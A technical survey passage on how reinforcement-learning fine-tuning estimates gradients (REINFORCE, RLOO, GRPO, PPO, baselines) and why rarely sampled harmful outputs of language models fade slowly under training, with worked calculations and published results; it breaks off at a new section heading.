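# Gradient variance and the suppression of rare harmful behaviours in reinforcement learning fine-tuning

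## How reinforcement learning fine-tuning estimates its gradient, and what makes a harmful behaviour rare

In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, developers have a language model answer a large set of prompts, score the answers, and adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This stage comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Developers use reinforcement learning to make models follow instructions, to improve their mathematics and programming, and to stop them producing harmful text, such as working instructions for a weapon.

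Reinforcement learning fine-tuning trains the model on answers it writes itself, so it deals well with common faults, but its effect on rare ones is harder to predict. A harmful answer that never comes up in training never gets a low score, and one that comes up once in a million attempts has only a small effect on the training signal. The signal also fluctuates from one batch of answers to the next, by an amount called the gradient variance, and these fluctuations can be far larger than the effect of the rare answer.

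### What the training maximises

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Reinforcement learning researchers treat the model as a *policy*, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ answers prompt $x$ with output $y$. A *rollout* is one complete output sampled from the policy during training.

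Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI produced the scores used to train its InstructGPT models. They asked contractors to rank between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, then trained a *reward model* on the rankings. This second network turns a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ into a single number, $r(x,y)$. Its loss is $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the output the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other output, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The difference between two rewards therefore represents the log-odds that a person would prefer one output to the other.

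The policy then trains against the reward model, with the objective

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward over the training prompts and the policy's own outputs. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, normally the model before reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues noted in *Back to Basics* (2024) that without the penalty, optimising against a reward model makes the text less coherent. The case for the penalty is weaker in mathematics and programming, where an automatic checker can replace the reward model. Liu, Chen and colleagues dropped it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*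 (2025), arguing that a rule-based checker stays accurate however far the policy moves. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many codebases for training reasoning models now turn it off.

For simplicity, let the reward be 1 for an acceptable output and 0 for a harmful one, and let $p$ be the *failure probability*, the chance that one rollout on a given prompt is harmful. The average reward on that prompt is then $1-p$, so raising it means lowering $p$. (Papers on mathematical reasoning usually write $p$ for the chance of success, which is $1-p$ in this notation.) With these rewards, the KL penalty stops the optimal policy from reducing $p$ to zero, but the minimum is very low. The policy that maximises the objective has the reference model's odds of harm multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.04$, the value used in the training run of *DeepSeekMath*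 (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the DeepSeek group, the factor is about one in 70 billion. If a rare failure survives training at such a setting, the objective is unlikely to be the cause. A more likely cause is the way training estimates the direction of improvement.

The convention also assumes that harmful outputs receive low scores, which is optimistic. Reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained on some of their labelers predicted the preferences of the remaining labelers 69.6% of the time, and the labelers themselves agreed in only about 73% of cases. Those figures concern preferences between pairs of answers, many of them presumably close, so they are a poor guide to how often a flagrantly harmful answer would be scored as acceptable. Still, Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", because the question required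 too much speculation about how somebody would use it. If a harmful output is scored as acceptable, more sampling only reinforces it, so this problem is separate from rarity.

### The REINFORCE estimator

Computing the gradient of average reward exactly would take a sum over every possible output, and there are far too many. Training estimates it from samples. The basic estimator, which Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, is

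$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_i - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

for $N$ rollouts $y_i$ with rewards $r_i$. The last factor is the *score*, the direction in which to move the parameters to raise the log-probability of that output fastest. The number in front of it, the reward minus a *baseline* $b$, is the *advantage*. A positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

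The estimator is correct on average because a probability times the gradient of its logarithm (the score) equals the gradient of the probability. Each output $y$ is sampled with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, so the average of reward times score over many rollouts approaches the sum, over all outputs, of each output's reward times the gradient of its probability. That sum is the gradient of average reward.

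Subtracting $b$ leaves this average, the *expected gradient*, unchanged. The outputs' probabilities sum to one, so a change of parameters that raises some must lower others by the same total. The scores, weighted by the probabilities of their outputs, therefore average to zero, and multiplying them by a constant keeps the average at zero. The baseline must not depend on the rollout whose score it multiplies, a condition that *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds into its proof.

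The baseline changes how much each rollout contributes to the gradient estimate. Suppose a prompt has $p = 0.01$. With $b = 0$, acceptable rollouts have advantage 1 and harmful ones 0, so a sampled failure contributes nothing, and the policy improves only because making acceptable outputs more likely leaves less probability for harmful ones. With $b = 1$, acceptable rollouts contribute nothing and each failure has advantage −1. With $b = 0.99$, the average reward, the advantages are +0.01 and −0.99. All three choices have the same expected gradient, but the updates from an actual batch differ greatly.

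The dependence on sampling is the main difficulty with rare failures. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual algorithms directly reduce the probability of a low-reward output only if that output appears among the samples. Otherwise its probability falls only indirectly, either because other outputs gain probability, leaving less for the harmful one, or because a penalty on similar outputs happens to carry over to it.

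### Four estimators in common use

Most current methods are versions of REINFORCE that differ in where the baseline comes from.

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, gets its baseline from a second network, the *critic*, which learns to predict the reward that a partly written output will eventually receive. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, combined this kind of advantage estimate with a limit on step size. PPO can take several gradient steps on one batch, and at each step it divides a sampled token's current probability by its probability when it was sampled. Once this ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction that the advantage favours, the gradient for that token drops to zero. In principle, this restrains the suppression of a sampled failure as much as the reinforcement of a good answer, but Ahmadian and colleagues found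 that the limit took effect less than 5% of the time in their preference training. The critic is a larger burden because it is typically as big as the policy, and Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, call its training notoriously unstable.

REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, does without a critic. Training draws a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares each one with the mean reward of the others:

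$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

Leaving out the rollout being assessed satisfies the independence condition, so the expected gradient stays exact. Ahmadian and colleagues argued for such simple methods after plain policy gradients beat PPO in their experiments by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. They attributed this to the pretrained model already concentrating its probability on a few tokens at each step, which makes variance much less of a problem than in games or robotics. This explanation is convincing for average reward but less reassuring for rare failures, because the same concentration keeps them out of the sample.

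*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the mean reward $\bar r$ of the whole group from each reward $r_i$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $s$, so that $A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/s$. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, but Zeng and colleagues observe that even industrial training often uses 16 or fewer.

Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which removes the division by $s$ and also a division by output length that had spread the penalty on a long bad answer thinly over its tokens. The result is equivalent to RLOO up to a constant factor. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that $r_i - \bar r$ equals the RLOO advantage times $(G-1)/G$. The learning rate absorbs this constant in practice, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*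 (2026) also notes. Division by the standard deviation is therefore what distinguishes GRPO. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction, stating that PPO and its relatives reduce to REINFORCE if every update uses fresh rollouts, with GRPO as the notable exception.

For a group of eight rollouts with rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages come out as follows.

| Group | Rollout | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
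|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 acceptable, 4 harmful | harmful | −0.57 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| | acceptable | +0.57 | +0.50 | +1.00 |
| 7 acceptable, 1 harmful | harmful | −1.00 | −0.875 | −2.65 |
| | acceptable | +0.14 | +0.125 | +0.38 |
| 8 acceptable | acceptable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues call the effect of the division a difficulty bias, since it raises the weight of prompts on which nearly all rollouts get the same reward. Bay and Yearick show that a GRPO update equals $s$ times the difference between the mean score of the acceptable rollouts and the mean score of the harmful ones, and that without the division the multiplier is $s^2$. If the score differences are equal, a seven-to-one group therefore produces an update 66% as large as an even group under GRPO, and 44% as large under Dr. GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says GRPO responds most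 strongly to prompts whose rollouts nearly all get the same reward. That is true of the lone harmful rollout in a seven-to-one group, whose advantage is more than twice what it would be in an even group, but not of the update as a whole.

The last row of the table shows a *silent group*, which is a group whose rollouts all get the same reward. The three group-based methods learn nothing from it. PPO differs slightly because a critic that correctly predicts $1-p$ leaves every acceptable rollout with a small positive advantage of $p$.

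### Variance and relative error

The *variance* of an estimate is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. A gradient has one component per parameter, and Zeng and colleagues follow the usual practice of adding up the variances of the components. *Relative error* is the standard deviation divided by the size of the quantity being estimated, which for a gradient is the length of the expected gradient.

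The variance of an estimate and its relative error can move in opposite directions. Suppose we estimate $p$, the probability of a harmful output, by counting the harmful outputs among $N = 1{,}000$ rollouts. The standard deviation of the estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. If $p$ is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.003 and the relative error is 31%. If $p$ falls to 0.0001, the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.0003, so the variance is a hundred times smaller, but the relative error grows to 316%. About nine in ten batches then contain no harmful outputs, and each of the others overstates $p$ at least tenfold. Reducing the relative error to 31% again would take 100,000 rollouts.

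A gradient that depends on sampled failures has the same difficulty. A training curve can look smooth, with low variance in the ordinary sense, even when the part of the gradient that concerns a rare failure is almost entirely noise.

### Two kinds of rarity

The public's exposure to harm depends on the overall rate of harm in use, which is the probability of failure on each prompt, weighted by how often people send that prompt and summed over all prompts. A small rate can arise in two ways. The harmful output may be unlikely on an ordinary prompt, as when millions of people ask a similar question and the model produces something dangerous once in a million answers. Or the prompt may be unlikely and the harm reliable, as when an odd phrase or an unusual situation sets off the behaviour nearly every time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues,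 2026) makes the corresponding distinction for safety testing, and observes that most existing work searches over inputs while drawing only one or a few outputs for each.

Unlikely outputs on ordinary prompts and behaviours that need a rare trigger can occur at the same rate in deployment, but they call for different remedies in training. More rollouts on ordinary prompts will eventually produce an unlikely output, but not a behaviour that needs a special trigger. The reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts. If those prompts were a fair sample of what users send, a trigger that occurs in one prompt per million had about a 3% chance of being among them. By contrast, a single pass over the roughly 144,000 questions in *DeepSeekMath*, at 64 rollouts each, makes 9.2 million rollouts. An output with a one-in-a-million chance on every prompt would appear in about nine of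 them if its probability held steady, which would give training a few examples to work on.

The distinction is not sharp. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewordings of a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a failure that seems to be a rare chance event with one phrasing may occur fairly reliably with another that nobody tried.

Either way, small probabilities matter at scale. At a million queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million produces one harmful output a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%. At a billion queries a day, the same rate produces an average of a thousand. A developer who tested such a model on 10,000 queries would have a 99% chance of seeing no harmful outputs.

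Researchers disagree about what training does to failures this rare. Some think the training signal weakens as failures become rarer, so their probability stops falling well above zero. Researchers working on variance reduction hope that a better baseline will extract more information from the same rollouts. Others would rather use computing power for larger groups, which are more likely to contain a failure to learn from. Specialists in rare-event simulation have long preferred to generate the rare event on purpose, and Zhao and colleagues, among others, have applied that idea to language models. A more optimistic view is that penalties on common failures generalise to related failures that were never sampled. Others suspect, contrary to all these views, that some failures, especially those behind a rare trigger, will be missed however many samples are drawn.

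## The view that the training signal fades before the failure is gone

Zhao and colleagues point out that as a policy improves, it produces harmful outputs less often, so the probabilities of those outputs receive fewer direct updates. On the pessimistic view of rare failures, the failure probability $p$ therefore drops quickly at first and then ever more slowly, and training ends while $p$ is still too high for a model that answers a billion queries a day.

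Variance is only part of the reason the training signal fades as $p$ falls. The expected gradient shrinks, so even a perfect estimate of it would move the policy less. The noise also grows relative to the expected gradient, and more batches contain no sampled failure. A better estimator can reduce the noise, but it cannot enlarge the expected gradient or penalise an output that was never sampled.

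### How the expected gradient shrinks

The simplest policy that shows the effect has one prompt, two possible outputs and one parameter. The parameter is the *logit* of the harmful output, $z$, which here is just the log-odds of harm, so $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With rewards of 1 and 0 as before, the average reward is $1-p$, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is

$$-p(1-p).$$

This is the expected push on the harmful logit. If training follows it with learning rate $\eta$, and we treat the number of steps $t$ as continuous, then $dz/dt = -\eta\,p(1-p)$. A change in the logit changes the probability at the rate $dp/dz = p(1-p)$, so

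$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2 \approx -\eta\,p^2 \quad\text{for small } p.$$

One factor of $p$ is there because a rare failure costs little average reward, which leaves little to gain by removing it. The other is there because moving the logit by a fixed amount changes a small probability by a small amount. The solution is

$$\frac{1}{p(t)} = \frac{1}{p(0)} + \eta t,$$

so $1/p$ grows linearly with training and $p$ eventually falls as $1/t$.

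Reducing $p$ from 1% to 0.1% raises $1/p$ from 100 to 1,000, which takes about $900/\eta$ steps ($905/\eta$ if we keep the factor $(1-p)^2$). Reducing it from 0.1% to 0.01% takes about $9{,}000/\eta$ steps, and each further tenfold drop takes ten times as long as the one before.

The number of sampled failures needed for a tenfold drop in $p$, by contrast, is about the same whatever the value of $p$. With the average reward as the baseline, nearly all of the update comes from rollouts that fail. In a step with $n$ rollouts, each failure lowers the logit by about $\eta/n$, and so lowers $p$ by about that proportion. A tenfold drop therefore takes about $2.3\,n/\eta$ failures, where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. With $\eta = 1$ and 64 rollouts per step, the figures are as follows.

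| Fall in $p$ | Steps | Rollouts | Sampled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.1% | 900 | 57,600 | 147 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 9,000 | 576,000 | 147 |
| 0.01% to 0.001% | 90,000 | 5.8 million | 147 |
| 0.001% to 0.0001% | 900,000 | 58 million | 147 |

A single sampled failure has as much effect at the bottom of the table as at the top, but at the bottom there are fewer of them per step. Computing the gradient exactly would eliminate the noise but not the slowdown, because the exact gradient also weights each output by its probability. Variance reduction alone therefore cannot remove the slowdown.

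A harsher penalty does not change the pattern either. Scoring a harmful output −99 instead of 0 makes the push a hundred times stronger and divides every time in the table by a hundred, but each row still takes ten times as long as the one above it. The harsher penalty also makes the effect of each sampled failure, and therefore the noise, a hundred times larger.

### Published convergence rates

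Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that the $1/t$ pattern holds for policies with any finite number of outputs, provided each output has its own logit. (The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total.) The shortfall from the best possible average reward shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by $t$ and, with learning rates of up to 1, no faster than a smaller constant divided by $t$. For two outputs that have rewards of 0 and 1 and start equally likely, the paper's bounds place $p$ between $1/(6t)$ and $20/t$ once $t$ is large. The calculation above gives about $1.25/t$ at the paper's learning rate of 0.4, after including the movement of the acceptable output's logit, which doubles the speed. Both bounds assume the exact gradient.

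The same paper shows that convergence becomes exponential if training adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out. But the policy it converges to still gives every output a nonzero probability. With a bonus of strength $\tau$, the odds of harm in the two-output case settle at $e^{-1/\tau}$, so reaching one in a million requires $\tau$ of about 0.07 or less. The exponential rate is also proportional to the smallest probability in the policy. If that is one in a million, the error takes millions of steps to halve, so the bonus is little practical help against rare failures.

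Other methods address the factor of $p$ directly. *Natural policy gradient* rescales the update so that every logit moves in proportion to the reward of its output, however rare the output is. With exact gradients, this also gives exponential convergence. When the gradient is estimated from the policy's own samples, however, the method must divide each sampled reward by the probability of the output that earned it. A rare output therefore causes a very large step, and the variance grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that natural policy gradient then has some chance of settling permanently on an inferior output. More generally, a method that learns only from its own samples, with no outside information about which outputs are best, can either be certain of reaching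 the best policy or converge faster than $1/t$, but not both.

This is the best theoretical support for the pessimistic view, but it covers only policies with a separate logit for each output and rewards without noise. The proof shows only that the chance of failure is above zero, and that chance may be very small for a policy that is already 99.9% acceptable. The trade-off also does not cover training that samples failures from a distribution other than the policy.

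GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards is a milder rescaling, and its benefit is limited. In a very large group the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the push on the harmful logit shrinks only as $\sqrt{p}$. Each further tenfold drop in $p$ would then take about 3.2 times as many steps as the last, instead of ten times as many. But this requires groups large enough to contain several failures each. When $p$ is far below $1/G$, almost every group that contains a failure contains exactly one, and the expected push is about $p\sqrt{G-1}$. For groups of eight that is $2.6p$, compared with about $0.9p$ without the division, so training goes about three times as fast, but $p$ still falls as $1/t$.

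Zhao and colleagues observed a slowdown of this kind in a small language model. They trained DistilGPT2 on the single prompt "This man is a", with a toxicity classifier as the reward and outputs of at most two tokens, so they could calculate the total probability of a list of offensive words without sampling. Under both RLOO and PPO, this probability fell quickly at first and then barely fell further. This is consistent with a $1/t$ decay, but the experiment does not rule out other decay curves. The classifier supplied the reward, but a hand-picked word list defined failure, so some of the remaining probability may belong to words that the classifier penalised only slightly.

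### Noise and missing failures

So far the gradient has been exact. To see what sampling adds, suppose a run has 200 steps, each with 512 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt. This gives 4,096 rollouts per step and $N = 819{,}200$ in total. If $p$ is constant across prompts and throughout the run, the run contains $Np$ failures on average, and the relative error of that count is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$.

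| $p$ | Expected failures in the run | Relative error of the count | Steps with no failure | Chance of none in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 819 | 3.5% | 1.7% | practically 0 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 82 | 11% | 66% | practically 0 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 8.2 | 35% | 96% | 0.03% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.8 | 110% | 99.6% | 44% |

At $p = 10^{-3}$ noise is a minor problem, because the run samples hundreds of failures and their total push is close to its expected value. At $10^{-5}$ the total is still roughly right, but it arrives in about eight separate updates. At $10^{-6}$ the expected push is a poor guide to any particular run. About 44% of runs contain no failure, 36% contain exactly one, and 20% contain two or more. The estimator is still correct on average, because a step that includes a failure pushes about 244 times harder than the expected gradient would. But a developer normally trains a model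 only once, so the result depends on how many failures that run samples.

These figures are optimistic for two reasons. First, the relative error of the count leaves out other sources of noise, such as differences among harmful outputs and fluctuations from acceptable rollouts, which depend partly on the baseline. Second, the figures assume that the harm is equally likely on every prompt, which is true of few harms. If only one prompt in a hundred can elicit the behaviour, all the expected counts fall by a factor of a hundred, and a failure with $p = 10^{-3}$ on those prompts would occur about eight times in the run.

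When a run contains no failures, changing the learning rate, the baseline or the size of the penalty cannot provide information about them, because each change only reweights rollouts that exist. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) analysed the opposite case, in which the rare event is a correct answer to a hard question. In a simplified model with two possible responses, the paper proved that the expected time to learn the answer by plain sampling grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the answer's initial probability. If hints make the correct answer reasonably likely to appear, the expected time grows only with log(1/p). In a simulation, GRPO without hints learned the easy problems and made no progress on the hard ones.

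Learning from a rare success is slow at first but speeds up, because reinforcing the success makes it more common. Penalising a rare failure instead makes the next one take longer to appear, so the long wait comes at the end, when developers are most likely to conclude that training has finished.

Ordinary reinforcement learning research gives little reason to put more effort into that last stage. Osband's *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) separates noise from the expected gradient much as above, but argues the opposite, that the expected gradient gives too much weight to situations the policy already handles well. The proposed method weights each sample according to the product of its advantage and its *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of its probability. Rare successes then count for more and rare failures for less. This is sensible for average reward, because a rare failure adds a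 lot of noise and barely lowers the average. It is wrong for a rare catastrophic output, because it weakens the direct penalty on that output. The method does help a policy that is stuck on a poor choice, but even then the eventual rate is unchanged. Mei and Osband prove in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) that the method converges to the best policy at a rate of order $1/t$.

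### When nearly all outputs earn the same reward

The calculations above use either toy policies or simple counting. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a related result for language models in general. For any one prompt, the length of the expected gradient is at most

$$6\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{SD}(r)^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the length of the output in tokens, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the model's logits respond to its parameters, and $\mathrm{SD}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's outputs. If nearly all outputs to a prompt earn the same reward, training on that prompt barely moves the model, whether the reward is good or bad. The Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients and is standard in this kind of training, does not solve the problem. It rescales the gradient of the whole batch,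 so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes a tiny share.

With rewards of 0 and 1, $\mathrm{SD}(r)$ is about $\sqrt{p}$ when failures are rare, so this bound shrinks only as the cube root of $p$. That would allow the gradient to fade much more slowly than it does for the one-parameter policy. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a tighter bound. When the probability of success on a prompt approaches 1, the expected gradient is at most a constant times the probability of any other outcome, which here is $p$. The constant is twice the maximum number of tokens times a bound on how strongly any logit responds to the parameters.

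Razin and colleagues experimented on an earlier generation of models, using PPO to train GPT-2 and T5-base on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. Before fine-tuning, they sampled ten outputs for each of 5,000 training prompts per dataset to estimate the mean and spread of each prompt's reward. Three datasets had many prompts with a low mean and almost no spread. Reinforcement learning changed these prompts' rewards less than those of other prompts. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the correlation between a prompt's initial spread and the later change in its reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning but 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning. On ToTTo, which asks for descriptions of tables, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.16. On IMDB film reviews, where few prompts had both a small spread and a low reward, the correlation was 0.72 under both methods.

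Raising the learning rate, the sampling temperature or the entropy bonus did not help. On NarrativeQA, the average training reward was 0.101 with reinforcement learning alone and 0.537 when a supervised stage came first. A smaller supervised stage, with labels for 1% of the prompts and 40% of the usual steps, led to a final reward 96% as high as the full stage did.

These results might only show that the policy never sampled a good output. To rule that out, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the gradient exactly. They first trained networks to spread their probability over several labels, then used reinforcement learning to reward a single label. For some examples, the rewarded label was not one the network had learned to give. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning could not reach a high reward on these examples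 in a reasonable time, while supervised training did so quickly. This is good evidence that a small expected gradient can stall a neural network's training even without sampling noise. It is less direct evidence about rare harms, because most of the stalled prompts had low rewards and rare good outputs, while a nearly safe model has high rewards and rare harmful outputs.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that, however accurately a reward model ranks outputs, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power $-1/3$. *Reward variance* is the spread of rewards over a policy's outputs, and they warn against confusing it with the variance of gradient estimates. High reward variance means a strong signal, since in the one-parameter policy it equals $p(1-p)$, which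 is exactly the size of the expected push, whereas high gradient variance means a noisy signal.

They then trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, with RLOO under several reward functions adjusted to a common scale. Initial reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in training reward after one epoch. One reward function ranked every pair of outputs correctly but gave them similar scores, and it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models with a wider spread of scores. A reward model that scores a dangerous answer only slightly below a dull one would have the same weakness, and would further reduce the already small training signal against the dangerous answer.

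Changing the objective can keep the gradient from vanishing in some cases, but not when failure is already rare. Arora and colleagues wanted models to abstain when they were likely to be wrong, so they gave abstaining a reward between those for success and error. With that reward set to 0.4, RLOO drove the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to abstain on every training problem, which left almost no gradient to change its behaviour. They then replaced the average reward with a weighted sum of the logarithms of the probability of success and the probability of avoiding error. This keeps the gradient large when a policy is stuck on abstaining or on errors, and with it the same model solved 21% of the problems and abstained on 58%. The logarithms make hardly any difference, however, when success is almost certain. In the one-parameter policy, the derivative of $\log(1-p)$ is $-p$, which shrinks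 as failures become rarer, just as the original gradient does.

### The objection from shared parameters

The one-parameter policy leaves out the main reason for optimism. A language model computes all its probabilities from the same parameters, rather than having a separate logit for each complete output, so a penalty on one harmful answer changes the probabilities of many others, including answers that were never sampled during training.

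The bound from Arora and colleagues is a partial answer to this objection because it allows for shared parameters. If $g$ is the average score of the harmful outputs on a prompt, then the gradient of $p$ is $p\,g$. Following the exact gradient on that prompt alone makes $1/p$ grow at the rate $\eta\lVert g\rVert^2$. Since $\lVert g\rVert$ cannot exceed the constant in the bound, $p$ cannot fall faster than $1/t$. But the constant may be enormous for a large model with long outputs, so the bound constrains the shape of the decline but is little help in estimating how many steps it takes.

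But developers train on many prompts, and the bound does not limit what other prompts contribute. Suppose a common failure on one set of prompts has a probability of 1%, a related failure elsewhere has a probability of one in a million, and any update that lowers the logit of the common failure lowers the logit of the rare one by $k$ times as much. If $k = 1$, the $900/\eta$ steps that reduce the common failure to 0.1% also reduce the rare one to one in ten million, even if the rare one is never sampled. On its own, the rare failure would have needed about $9{,}000{,}000/\eta$ steps. Progress still slows over time, because the common failure's probability declines as $1/t$, but the rare failure's probability now declines in proportion to it.

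The benefit depends heavily on $k$. At $k = 0.5$, a tenfold drop in the common failure's rate lowers the rare failure's rate by a factor of only 3.2. At $k = 0$, the rare failure's rate does not change, and if $k$ is negative, each penalty on the common failure makes the rare one more likely.

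## The view that a better baseline helps

Training follows a noisy estimate of the expected gradient, and the baseline affects how noisy that estimate is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, makes the usual case that baselines can greatly reduce the variance of the estimate without changing its average. *Tracking the Moving Frontier* (2026) criticises GRPO and similar methods for estimating the baseline from only $G$ rollouts, which makes the advantages noisy too.

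Less noise also makes larger steps safe. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, start from a standard result in optimisation theory. A step with learning rate $\eta$ raises the average reward, in expectation, by at least

$$\Big(\eta - \tfrac{L\eta^2}{2}\Big)\lVert g\rVert^2 - \tfrac{L\eta^2}{2}\,V,$$

where $g$ is the expected gradient, $V$ is the variance of the estimate, and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change as the parameters move. The loss from noise grows with the square of the learning rate, so there is a best value, $\eta = 1/\big(L(1+R^2)\big)$, where $R$ is the relative error. When noise dominates, halving the variance nearly doubles both the best learning rate and the guaranteed improvement.

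In practice the benefit has limits. *Zero Collapse* (2026), which studied rewards that drop suddenly to zero, found that a baseline steadied REINFORCE at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ but did not prevent failed runs at $10^{-4}$. The baseline made much less difference with an optimiser that adapts its step size, as most language-model training uses.

### The minimum-variance baseline and its substitutes

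The constant baseline with the lowest variance for a given prompt is

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\lVert s\rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s\rVert^2\big]},$$

where $s$ is the score of a rollout and $r$ its reward. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives it for language models. Because the baseline does not affect the expected gradient, minimising the variance is the same as minimising the average of $\lVert s\rVert^2(r-b)^2$, which is a quadratic in $b$. The solution is an average of the rewards in which rollouts with long scores count for more. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), any other baseline $b$ adds exactly $\mathbb{E}[\lVert s\rVert^2]\,(b-b^*)^2$ to the variance.

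Measuring $\lVert s\rVert$ requires a separate gradient for each rollout, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. Zeng and colleagues note that most methods therefore omit the weights and estimate the plain average reward. The weighted and plain averages are equal if all scores have the same norm.

In *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025) did the extra computation that the weights require. They estimated $b^*$ for each rollout from the other rollouts in its group and counted the KL penalty as part of the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems for up to 285 steps. They also tried a learning rate that rises and falls with the measured signal-to-noise ratio, following the formula above.

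| Method | AMC23 | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Variance ÷ squared signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 47.5 | 83.9 | 70.6 | 23.8 | 16,700 |
| GRPO | 52.5 | 85.6 | 70.2 | 23.1 | 14,300 |
| Minimum-variance baseline | 55.0 | 85.9 | 71.8 | 25.7 | 13,400 |
| The same, with adaptive learning rate | 57.5 | 87.2 | 72.2 | 24.6 | – |

The first four columns of figures are percentages of problems solved. The minimum-variance baseline scored slightly higher than the other methods with a fixed learning rate on all four benchmarks. Its 2.5-point lead over GRPO on AMC23 is one problem out of 40. The last column is the squared relative error, which fell from about 129 with RLOO to 116 with the minimum-variance baseline. By the formula above, that would justify a learning rate about 25% higher.

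Zeng and colleagues kept the average reward as the target and tried to estimate it better. With four rollouts per prompt, a prompt's own average is a poor guide to its true value. The average over the whole batch is much steadier but ignores differences between prompts. Their *shrinkage baseline* combines the two:

$$b = (1-\lambda)\,\hat\mu_{\text{prompt}} + \lambda\,\hat\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{v}{v+s^2}.$$

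Here $v$ is the typical sampling variance of a prompt's average and $s^2$ is the variance of the true averages across prompts. The noisier the individual prompt averages, the more weight the batch average gets in the baseline. Both averages are leave-one-out, as in RLOO, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased.

Compared with RLOO, the shrinkage baseline raised accuracy on mathematics by 2.3% to 5.5% in relative terms for two Qwen2.5-Math models, and on logic puzzles by 4.8% to 15.2%. It reduced gradient variance by 11%, 17%, 32% and 67% in four training runs. Zeng and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model of human preferences, which is closer to how developers train models to avoid harm. The trained model's win rate rose from 55.3% to 56.7% on a benchmark of open-ended requests and from 20.2% to 23.4% on a creative writing benchmark. None of these tests measured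 harmful outputs.

If cutting the variance by 67% allowed a learning rate three times as high, each tenfold drop in the failure probability $p$ would take a third as many steps, but each drop would still take more steps than the one before.

### A baseline that remembers

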